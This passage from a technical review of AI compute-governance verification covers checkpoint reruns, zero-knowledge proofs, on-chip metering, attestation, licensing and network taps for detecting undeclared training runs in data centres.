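Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit therefore turns to proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them. If W_i is one checkpoint and W_{i+k} is the next, saved k steps later, the verifier trains from W_i on the declared data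 for k steps and obtains W′_{i+k}. The segment passes if

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, and ε is a small tolerance.

Spot checks work well if much of the transcript is false. If the operator invented 100 of 1,000 segments, checking 50 at random would find at least one false segment more than 99% of the time. If only one were false, 50 random checks would find it 5% of the time, so it matters a great deal which segments the verifier checks. Jia and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for choosing them, and Shavit suggests that the operator could disclose how far the weights moved in each segment so that the verifier knows where to look.

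The tolerance is necessary because training does not repeat exactly. Chips round their results, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. If a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a large cluster the order can vary between runs, and each small difference carries over into later steps. Using a different type of chip can make the problem worse, so Shavit suggests the verifier may need a separate set of machines for each type.

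Results drift further apart over longer segments, so the verifier must allow a larger tolerance, which makes forgery easier. Shorter segments require more checkpoints, which the operator would have to keep until the verifier had finished. For a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, the weights in 1,000 checkpoints would fill 1,340 terabytes.

Shavit cites two later papers, both from 2022, by Zhang and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, that demonstrated forged proofs-of-learning able to pass the original checks. He thought the whole literature still relied on rules of thumb, without proofs of security. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open research problem.

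Shavit also needs a stronger guarantee than Jia and colleagues, who were trying to stop an outsider who had only the finished model and the unordered training data. A state that breaks a treaty can base its forgery on the real transcript, and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than it used on the training. Shavit calls the stronger guarantee "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it as an open problem.

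He does suggest some partial defences. An operator could present one long run as many short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. To prevent this, the rules could require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so its transcript would have to include that model's history.

As another defence, the chip could record a hash of the settings and data before training begins. At that point the operator does not know when the snapshots will come or what the weights will be, so it cannot prepare a false transcript to match them. But in some kinds of reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data during training, so there is no complete dataset to hash in advance.

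The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so the operator has to submit its transcript without knowing how the verifier will check it.

Developers are unlikely to hand over their data and weights, so the checks would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator would first give the verifier only hashes of the transcript, then later load the actual files onto the cluster. The cluster would confirm that the files match the hashes, rerun the chosen segments and report only whether they passed. It could then test whether the training complied with the rule, for example by adding up the computation or measuring the model's abilities.

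*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses the same combination of advance commitments, random sampling and reruns on isolated machines, but it collects the evidence mainly from network taps and makes checks of chip memory optional.

### Proof by cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof would make a rerun and a trusted cluster unnecessary. The operator publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of its secret data that prevents it from changing the data later, then runs the computation and produces a short proof that the result is correct. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the work. In 2023, Shavit rejected the idea for large-scale training because such proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights.

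Most of the progress since then has been on inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The company suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

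According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary 24-thread processor can check it in 17 seconds. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as normal operation across the tests, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, clarifies that "normal operation" here means the time the GPUs take to read the same text as a prompt, not to write it.

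FlashProve also proves a slightly different calculation from the one that AI services perform. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, always picks the next token in a fixed way and handles at most 1,024 tokens. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the developers compared 192 replies from the ordinary model with those from the whole-number version, and none matched at every position. An honest operator that used normal arithmetic could therefore fail the check.

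Other systems avoid this problem but have their own drawbacks. *Sable* (2026) describes one that proves inference bit for bit but reveals parts of the calculation. Secret model weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Song, an independent researcher, instead proposes proving a random sample of the calculation that the service actually performed. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth of the computation would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof.

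Training is much harder to prove. FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, and that commitment then covers about 16 million requests because the weights stay the same. During training the weights change at every step, so repeating the commitment for a million steps would take the same machine about 74 years, not counting the time to prove the training itself. A system built for training could avoid some of this work, but it would also have to prove the backward pass and the weight update.

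*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proofs of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. It cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. The method in *zkLLMPoT* instead proves how well a finished model performs on tests that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training had lasted. Such a proof could support a rule about what models can do, but it does not show how much computation went into training them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, two groups, at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, are considering how to prove the amount of computation used in training.

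Cryptography could at best take over the checking of transcripts. Snapshots would still be needed, because even a fast proof of training would show only that the operator carried out a declared run as described, not that the same chips did nothing else that month. The firmware records the weights in memory whether or not the operator has declared the job, so snapshots can reveal undeclared work.

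### What snapshots would miss

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Shavit suggests that the operator could declare the location and the chip could save a copy of the program it was running, which the verifier would later compare with the source code. A stricter option is for the chip to run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. Baker and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2025, because an operator can write its software to disguise where the model and data are.

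The verifier also needs a transcript for every job on a sampled chip, however small, because one shard does not reveal the size of the run it came from. Shavit thinks inference could be covered similarly, by tracing the weights in memory back to the training that produced them. But a company running a downloaded model has no transcript, so the verifier would need records from the original developer or a list of known models.

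AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which has no weights to record. Shavit has no reliable way for the firmware to tell such work from training, so he accepts that some chips would have to be exempt. He would also like to spare education and small research projects the burden of compliance. The system could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the operator allowed the verifier to monitor. The verifier would have to push to monitor more chips over time.

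Even a small exemption could allow a large training run. If an operator with 100,000 H100s could exempt 5% of them, those 5,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, six times the EU threshold. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they cannot work together on a large model, but he leaves open how an inspector would check their wiring.

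## Could chips count and report their own computation?

A verifier needs the operator's full training record to check a snapshot. On-chip metering would require much less information. Each chip would count its own operations, sign the total with a secret key and report it, and the verifier would add up the totals.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of claim that such reports could support. Compute accounting measures how much computation a job used. Workload classification separates AI from other work, or training from inference. Detailed workload verification confirms a specific fact about the model or its data, such as whether the developer ran a required safety test. A compute threshold requires accounting to measure the run and classification to exclude inference, but it does not require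 detailed verification. According to research that Ansari cites, detailed verification is not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Signing a count

A chip that signs its own count needs a meter and a small security module. The module creates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key, which the verifier receives before measurements begin. The module signs each measurement with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. To stop the operator from submitting an old report, the verifier can send a new random number with each request and have the chip include it in its answer.

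The signature does not show that the meter counted correctly or counted the right thing. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities a chip could meter, including uses of its arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, data sent to other chips, energy and clock cycles. They report an argument by James Petrie, who designs such hardware, that clock cycles are a good choice if the chip meters only one quantity, because they are relatively easy to track and less at risk of tampering.

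A cycle count gives only an upper limit on computation. A chip that runs two billion cycles a second, with at most 500,000 operations in each, has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, similar to an H100's. In about six days it runs 10^15 cycles and could perform up to 5 × 10^20 FLOP. A training job at 40% utilisation would perform only 2 × 10^20, so the cycle count would overstate its computation by a factor of 2.5. Counting uses of the arithmetic units would be more accurate, but the meter would have to cover both the floating-point and the integer units, because an operator could move work between them.

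### From chip totals to one run

Even perfect counts would not show how large a training run was, because training many small models or running a busy chatbot can use as much computation as training one very large model. If the total for all of an operator's chips stays below the threshold, the verifier can rule out a violation. Above that level, the verifier has to find out which operations contributed to which model.

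*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a "receipt" to every intermediate result, such as a gradient or a piece of the model. A guarantee processor beside each AI chip would record how much computation went into the result and pass this record to the next processor along with the result. An auditor could then trace the finished weights back to their random starting values and add up the computation along the way.

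Simply adding receipts together would count some of the work many times. Suppose two chips train a model together, and each performs 10 units of computation per step. After one step, the new weights carry a receipt for 20 units. Both chips start the next step from these weights, so each produces a gradient with a receipt for 30 units. These add up to 60, but the chips have performed only 40 units, because the 20 from the first step appear in both receipts. After ten steps, simple addition would give 20,460 units instead of 200. The receipts therefore have to record where each part of the computation came from, so that the auditor counts it once.

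Receipts would solve two of the problems that defeat simpler devices. They would not count ordinary inference, because answers to users do not feed into any weights. If a developer paused a run in March and resumed it in June, the saved weights would still carry the receipt for the work done by March. Receipts can also cover a model's outputs, so they could include the text a model writes for its own reinforcement learning.

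But an operator could strip the receipt from a saved model and reload the weights as if someone else had trained them. To catch this, the verifier would have to treat any weights without a receipt as suspect, including those of the many open models trained on ordinary chips.

The verifier also needs reports from every chip that took part. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could otherwise report some of its chips and conceal the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the reports against the operator's total capacity. In their scheme, chips issue a signed certificate for each job with the chip-hours it used. An operator with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it says the chips were busy almost all the time but its certificates cover only 6.2 million chip-hours, a million are missing, enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s. The operator could claim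 that the chips were idle, so the verifier would need other evidence of how busy they were, such as power readings.

Chips could also keep a permanent count of the certificates they have issued, which would reveal whether the operator had withheld any. To stop an operator from mixing monitored and unmonitored chips, each chip could require proof that the others in its cluster run the same monitoring software before exchanging data with them.

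### Where to put the meter

Ansari's 2026 review compares three designs for on-chip metering and concludes that the whole approach still needs research and development.

| Design | What it measures | New hardware | Time needed | Built so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks spread through the chip | How much the chip works | Thousands of small circuits in each new chip | About 5.5–8 years, on a general estimate for on-chip mechanisms | Circuit design on paper |
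| Guarantee processor in a protected enclosure | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, and possibly its memory | A new part of the chip, a plug-in device or a replacement network card | 3.7–7.9 years if built into the chip, less if added later | A prototype that measures power |
| Existing performance counters | Operations, memory use, traffic and power | None, but new protection for the readings | No firm estimate; firmware is quicker to change than silicon | Counters on current chips, without that protection |

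Petrie proposed the security blocks. Each would contain fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. A block would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and would control a small piece of circuitry that the chip needs. When the allowance reached zero, the block would stop that circuitry until it received a new signed licence.

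The design is robust because an attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but Ansari points out that the blocks would lie exposed across the chip's surface with no single enclosure around them. The blocks would measure only how much a chip had worked, so a verifier would need another way to learn which chips had worked together and whether they were training a model.

The guarantee processor, the central part of a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), could supply that information. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small processor with a published design that checks the chip's work against an agreed rule. It then issues a signed certificate showing only that the chip followed the rule, so the developer's code and weights stay private.

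In the most secure version, called an interlock, all data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip. The processor would encrypt outgoing data and give the keys only to chips on a declared list, which would also provide a record of the chips in each cluster.

The guarantee processor would not have to watch every multiplication. A developer could declare the large operations in advance, and the processor could calculate their cost. Multiplying a table of m × k numbers by one of k × n takes about

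2 × m × k × n FLOP

so multiplying two square tables with 8,192 numbers on each side takes 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, or about a thousandth of a second on an H100 at full speed. The processor could repeat a random sample of the work to check the declaration. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it fast enough to check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 0.5% of the chip's power to compute.

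They also consider three less demanding methods: logging everything for a human auditor, scanning ordinary code for signs of forbidden work, and letting developers use the chips only through approved programming tools. Logging is the simplest but exposes the most information, while approved tools would restrict how researchers write their programs.

The closer the interlock is to the AI chip's processor, the more it can monitor and the faster it must be. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with nearby chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take roughly 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively, or an equivalent amount of extra circuitry. Ansari considers the overall loss of performance an open engineering question.

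The easiest interlock to add to existing machines would replace the network card. It would catch traffic between servers but not traffic inside a scale-up domain, which uses separate links. The card could also read the AI chip's memory directly, although a sophisticated operator might be able to fake what it reads.

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would be more secure than adding it to finished chips, but it would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. If chip makers started in October 2026, they would complete the change between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne put so much effort into versions that operators could add to finished chips because they wanted the devices ready by 2027, in time for the largest data centres then planned. The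 prototype they mention takes detailed power measurements, so it has not shown that a guarantee processor can follow a training run across many chips.

Using the counters already on chips would be a quicker way to start. According to Ansari, the H100 tracks operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. But its designers intended these counters for debugging, and the operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Ansari recommends them mainly for domestic regulation with cooperative cloud companies, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

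Rahman and Tajdari say that when the operator owns the machines, a regulator could rely on such readings only if the chip guaranteed that the operator could not switch them off, alter them or feed invented ones into the monitoring system. None of the readings their classifier uses is a count of operations. They note that reading more detailed counters with Nvidia's debugging tool makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. A regulator would need a method that slows jobs much less.

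The accuracy of chips' power and energy readings is a separate problem. Kimpson and colleagues found that Nvidia specifies an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on two old generations of chip, but gives no figure for the A100's total energy counter. A regulator could calibrate the counter with an outside meter. Rahman and Tajdari did something similar on a small scale, comparing one desktop GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug.

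*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines what a verifier can learn without trusting the chip's firmware or counters. The method measures timing and memory behaviour, which vary with how hard the chip is working. These measurements give statistical signs of activity that could support or contradict an operator's account, but they fall far short of a signed total in FLOP.

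### What attestation can show

Current chips can sign reports about themselves, which is called attestation. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware (secure boot), and it can then sign a report for a verifier to check. Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of features that hide a customer's code and data from the machine's owner while a program runs.

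A basic attestation report shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not whether the program trains a model or how much computation it has done. To show those things, the machine must also sign a record of the code and data it loads.

Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on such records in 2025. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the server's main processor and its AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which the machine uses to sign any code or data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures and calculate how much computation the training took. A program inside the protected environment could instead do the checking and reveal only the result, so that the auditor doesn't see the code and data.

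Parts of this already work. Baker and colleagues cite a limited, open-source version of such certificates. They also describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, used confidential computing to run safety evaluations. The pilot dealt with detailed verification of a model and did not count the computation in a large training run.

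In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked within a single server but did not yet cover several servers at once, whereas a frontier run needs thousands. The same version also blocked other devices from reading the AI chip's memory directly, so a guarantee processor that relied on such access could not monitor the chip while the feature was switched on. Nvidia did not claim that this version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

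A more basic problem is that signed records cover only the jobs the operator chooses to record. The operator can restart the machine with ordinary software and train a model without producing a record. Baker and colleagues would prevent this with firmware that the operator cannot remove and that issues a certificate for every job.

In their scheme, the operator declares whether each job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The firmware checks the declaration against the running code. It has to monitor what happens inside the cluster, because an operator could hide a newly trained model in output that looks like something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises reliably as an unsolved problem.

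### Licences and off-switches

The same on-chip count can support both monitoring and enforcement, and descriptions of on-chip metering often confuse the two. A monitoring system lets the chip keep working and tells the verifier what it did, while an enforcement system slows or stops the chip unless someone authorises it to continue.

Offline licensing is the best-developed proposal for enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a signed licence that a regulator issues for a fixed amount of work, a meter that tracks how much of that work the chip has done, and a throttle that restricts the chip when the licence runs out. Ansari describes one proposal in which the chip would then fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences that unlock extra features on a processor.

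The chip has to reject invalid licences without contacting the regulator. It stores the regulator's public key in memory that the operator cannot change, and uses the key to detect forged licences. Each licence specifies one chip, so the operator cannot copy it for use on others. Each new licence also has a higher number than the one before, so the chip can reject a licence it has already used.

A licence for 10^21 FLOP would let one H100 train for about 29 days at 40% utilisation. It would not stop a large run, because 100,000 chips with one such licence each could together perform 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would still need to know which chips were working on the same model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using FlexHEG devices to enforce a fixed limit on computation, but acknowledges that operators could evade it in the same way, by splitting a task to stay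 under the limit.

Off-switches are a stronger form of enforcement. Petrie's security blocks would make a chip unusable if it stopped receiving licences, even if nobody had used it to break a rule. The licence issuer could therefore shut down a country's AI data centres, which many governments and companies would reject.

Monitoring is also easier to protect. According to Petrie and Aarne, a monitoring device needs an enclosure that reveals tampering, so that an operator could not interfere with many chips unnoticed. A device that enforces a promise about future use must also permanently disable the chip before an attacker can get past the controls. Otherwise, a government that no longer cared about being caught could break open the enclosures and train any model it liked.

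*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include on-chip verification and four include off-switches, but only two include both, so the two functions are separate choices in these proposals.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise that would let the verifier see every licence but not refuse any. The operator would set aside a few of its own chips to approve licence requests, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. A hidden data centre could not keep running without sending requests that the verifier would notice. An enemy could still cripple the operator's data centres by sabotaging the approving chips, so Baker and colleagues recommend keeping spares in highly secure locations.

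## What could a device on the network see?

Counters, signed reports and licences all need hardware that the operator cannot alter, either in the chip or beside it. A network tap attaches to the cables instead, so a verifier can supply it and an operator can add it to machines that are already running. It copies the traffic no matter what firmware the chips use. The evidence it can collect about training depends on which cable it taps. The cables closest to the chips carry the most direct evidence but are the hardest to record.

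### Copying the traffic

The simplest kind of tap is a passive splitter. Manufacturers can make one by fusing the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light crosses over. A splitter contains no electronics, so it adds no delay and cannot alter the data, but it does make the signal dimmer. If 10% of the light goes to the tap, the original receiver loses

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels

and the joints and imperfect glass can add another 0.3 decibels. A link can afford to lose only a few decibels in total, and its cables and connectors already use up some of that. Cankaya calculates that a 90/10 splitter still fits on a 400-gigabit link over single-mode fibre, the type that suits longer distances. However, measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links receive much less light than others. Cankaya therefore expects a loss of even half a decibel to cause more failures across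 a large site, and prefers splitters that divert only 5%.

The tap then has to read a very faint signal. At 400 gigabits a second, a good receiver can usually work with a tenth of the light. The best receiver Cankaya found for the next generation of links needs about three times as much light, so a tap on those links would need an amplifier or a more sensitive detector. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* still lists passive splitting at these speeds under realistic conditions as an open question.

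An active tap receives the signal and sends it on again. This adds some delay, and the link goes down if the tap fails. However, the tap can change the timing of packets and rewrite parts of their headers (addresses and other delivery information), both of which an operator could otherwise use to hide messages. Active taps suit the edge of the building because users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token and would not notice a slightly longer delay.

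Both kinds record traffic with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA separates each packet's contents from its headers, hashes the contents and sends the hash to the verifier with a time stamp. Operators rarely keep headers, so if the hash covered them, operators could not later produce the exact data that was hashed. Speed is not a serious obstacle, since by Cankaya's count twelve hashing circuits can process about 410 gigabits a second and take up only 13% of an FPGA that costs about $4,000.

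*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* leaves out the tap's own time stamps, because a corrupt tap could hide data in their last digits. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when each hash arrives.

### Re-running a sample of the work

A hash alone reveals nothing about training, so the operator has to keep the original data and a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to a prompt or a downloaded file. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data onto isolated machines inside the data centre, much like the trusted cluster in Shavit's design. To check inference, these machines run the declared model on the recorded prompt and compare the result with the recorded answer.

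As with inspections of chips, checking a small random sample of records can be enough to expose misreporting. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. The number of checks needed does not grow with the data centre's traffic.

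The operator fails the check if it can't produce the data behind a hash. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* warns that deterrence weakens if a cheating operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. The two sides would have to measure how often honest work produces a mismatch and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

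A rerun of inference can match the original exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

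Unless reruns of training were exact, they would have the same problem with tolerances and forged transcripts as Shavit's design. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to confirm, from the traffic between a cluster's chips, that the cluster ran only the declared work.

### Where to put the taps

Cankaya compares taps at several points between the edge of the building and the chips. The costs below are Cankaya's estimates from April 2026 and cover only parts, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the tap. The dollar figures come from applying the percentages to Colossus 1, a 200,000-chip data centre that belongs to the AI company xAI and cost about $9.3 billion.

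| Tap point | What passes there | How much a tap can record | Share of data-centre cost | Cost at Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Prompts, answers, commands, files | All of it | About 0.01% or less | Up to $0.9 million |
| Storage network | Training data, model weights, checkpoints | Hashes of all of it | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
| Optical links between and within pods | Gradients and other intermediate results | A random sample | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |
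| Copper links within a rack | Exchanges among chips that share one copy of a model | Nothing without new hardware from vendors | No estimate | No estimate |

### The edge of the building

To estimate the traffic at the edge, Cankaya starts with a unit of 32 servers, each with eight Nvidia chips, or 256 GPUs in all. DeepSeek has published figures for similar servers that run its models. One server can read about 73,700 tokens of prompts a second or write about 14,800 tokens of answers. If the unit divides the work in roughly the same way as DeepSeek, six servers read prompts and 26 write answers:

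26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second

A token of English text averages about four characters, but chatbots usually send each token separately, wrapped in a label that gives the model's name, the time and other details. In OpenAI's format, one short word takes up 228 characters. Allowing 250 bytes per token gives

385,000 × 250 ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

Prompts add less than 2 megabytes a second, because a whole prompt needs only one label. An ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second network card could therefore monitor the entire unit, which costs more than $10 million, using less than a tenth of the card's capacity.

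A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such units and would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Real traffic could be much higher, since it also includes backups, software updates and diagnostics, and Cankaya had no data on the actual mix. The cost estimate therefore allows for 100 times as much traffic, or 60 terabits a second. Monitoring that much traffic would take 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers (the parts that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, or $885,000 in total.

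Storage could cost the operator more than the taps, and Cankaya's figure does not include the drives. At 600 gigabits a second, the operator would have to keep 6.5 petabytes of data a day, although the labels repeat and should compress well. With 100 times as much traffic, it would be 650 petabytes a day.

An edge tap misses gradients that stay inside the building, but it records everything that enters or leaves. In principle this is enough to expose hidden training, because the operator has to send in instructions and eventually get something useful out. If the declared work explains everything that leaves, then no results of undeclared work have left. The operator could still carry out a hidden run, but might be unable to use the resulting model.

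The verifier focuses on outgoing data because it cannot control what comes in. Prompts can contain anything, so an operator could easily hide commands in them. Outgoing data are more predictable, since the verifier can rerun the declared model and see what the answers should have been. Nobody can recompute certain outgoing details, such as chip temperatures and precise times, so an operator could hide a message in them. The rules could limit how many of these details leave the building and require a fixed format for them.

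Cankaya guesses that such limits would leave the operator a hidden channel of about 100 bits a second, but stresses that measurements on real traffic are needed. At that rate, sending a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 (1.34 terabytes) out of the building would take about 3,400 years. Even if the true capacity were 10,000 times higher, the transfer would take four months.

The operator could leave the model where it is and smuggle out only its answers. At 16 bits per token, 100 bits a second would carry about 540,000 tokens a day. That is far too little to run a commercial service, but it could be enough for a government that wanted a secret model's advice on weapons or military plans. Edge taps are therefore much better at stopping the theft or mass use of a hidden model than at stopping a few valuable uses of it.

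Encryption at the edge is a manageable problem. Companies usually decrypt users' messages before they reach the AI chips, so the tap can go after the decryption step. If the traffic is still encrypted there, the operator can save the keys and supply them when the verifier asks for a sample.

### The storage network

A tap on the storage network can provide clear evidence of training. If a server loads one set of weights on Monday and saves a different set on Tuesday, something has changed the model. The tap's records could also link a job that paused in March to one that resumed in June, because the second job would load the weights that the first had saved.

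Storage traffic comes in bursts. In DeepSeek's storage system, it peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second but averages about 3. Cankaya uses this pattern to reduce the cost of the taps. The storage links of a 256-GPU unit could in theory carry 25.6 terabits a second, but several units could share a group of FPGAs with capacity for about 3 terabits a second per unit, roughly twice the average load. The operator would then have to avoid loading models on all the units at once.

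The parts would cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a unit worth about $12 million, which gives the estimate of 0.3–0.5%. This assumes the storage network already uses single-mode fibre somewhere along the path. If it doesn't, replacing the transceivers on one set of links would add about $40,000, or another 0.3%.

The taps would send only hashes, because copying all the traffic would take at least as much storage as the data centre already has. The operator would keep the data until the verifier had finished its checks. The operator would normally keep training datasets and the weights of finished models anyway.

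Storage taps can't detect secret use of a model the operator has declared, because loading the model looks legitimate. An operator could also try to avoid the storage network during a hidden run by keeping checkpoints in the servers' own memory and drives. But it would still have to bring in the training data, which takes up 34 terabytes for the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example, and pass it off as data for some other purpose.

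### The links between pods

When a training run is too large for one pod, its gradients have to cross the links between pods. This is where a tap can observe large-scale training most directly. In Cankaya's example, 256 links connect the 256-GPU unit to the rest of the cluster, and each can carry 400 gigabits a second in both directions:

256 × 400 × 2 = 204,800 gigabits per second

This is about 270,000 times what the unit sends through the edge of the building. At full load, a complete recording would fill 2.2 million terabytes a day.

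Cankaya proposes sampling the traffic, because hashing all of it would not solve the problem. The operator can't store that many gradients, and if it recreated them later, a single different bit would produce a completely different hash. In this design, every link gets a passive splitter, so the operator has no unmonitored link to use. The 256 monitoring fibres run to an optical switch, which connects one of them at random to a device that records the data itself, not just a hash.

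The switch would cost $10,000–15,000, the FPGA $5,000, and the splitters very little. Cankaya rounds the total up to $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

A small sample can be enough because a gradient, like a snapshot of the weights, is practically unique. Each transfer would carry a label giving the job, model layer and training step. The verifier could rerun that step from a declared checkpoint and check whether it produced the same gradient. Without the labels, the verifier would have to search an enormous number of intermediate results for a match.

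If an operator hides training in 1% of the traffic, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least some of it. Cankaya's design captures far more than that, at 0.01% of the unit's capacity, or about 20 gigabits a second. This would add up to 216 terabytes a day if the device kept everything. A real system could record much less often and still catch a run that lasted for months, provided the reruns were reliable.

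Encryption is a bigger obstacle here than at the edge. Nvidia plans to extend confidential computing to the links between its chips. The keys would then stay inside the hardware, so the operator could not decrypt a sample even if it wanted to cooperate. An agreement could require the operator to leave the monitored links unencrypted. This would change little for now, because Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their AI chips, and Cankaya did not expect efficient encryption across Nvidia clusters before the company's Rubin generation.

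### The links within a pod and a rack

Taps deeper inside a pod would also capture the traffic among chips that share one copy of a model. But many short links use multimode fibre, a cheaper type in which light takes several paths, and these links have almost no light to spare. Cankaya finds that they would still work with a passive tap only if the tap took 5% of the light and the cables ran directly between devices, without the usual patch panels. Even then, the tap would probably receive too little light to read the signal.

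The operator could switch to single-mode fibre, as much of the industry is already doing. This would add about 0.1% to the cost if done when the data centre is built, or about 1% if a finished one is converted. The cost of conversion is the main reason that estimates for the compute network go as high as 1.5%. Cankaya expects the links between the two layers of switches inside a pod to be the lowest practical place for a tap in most data centres.

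Below that level, the links are often copper. The newest carry 224 gigabits a second on each lane by using four voltage levels, and a signal can lose up to 45 decibels on the way, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its original power. The receiving chip needs elaborate processing to recover the data, so a device that simply drew off part of the signal could not read it.

All traffic between chips in an Nvidia rack passes through switch chips called NVSwitches, which turn the incoming signals back into clean bits before sending them on. A small circuit added to the switch chip could copy a random sample of those bits to a monitoring port. Cankaya estimates that the circuit would take up about as little space as the test circuits that chips already contain, and would not delay the original traffic. Since each switch chip serves many links, the verifier would have far fewer devices to install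 and inspect than if it put one on each cable.

Building a monitor into the switch chip is the most promising way to monitor a rack, but only the switch maker can change the proprietary chip's design. Finished switches have no port that exposes the traffic. The maker would have to design and manufacture a new chip, and operators would have to replace their old switches.

The alternative is to modify a retimer, a chip that cleans up a weakening signal partway along a copper link. It also recovers the bits, so it could pass a copy to the verifier. But current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay at each step, and those for the newest links would probably add more. Standard retimers also have no output for the copied data, so their makers would have to cooperate too. Cankaya expects both approaches to be costly and to need at least a year of work before manufacturing could start.

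### When a run never crosses a tap

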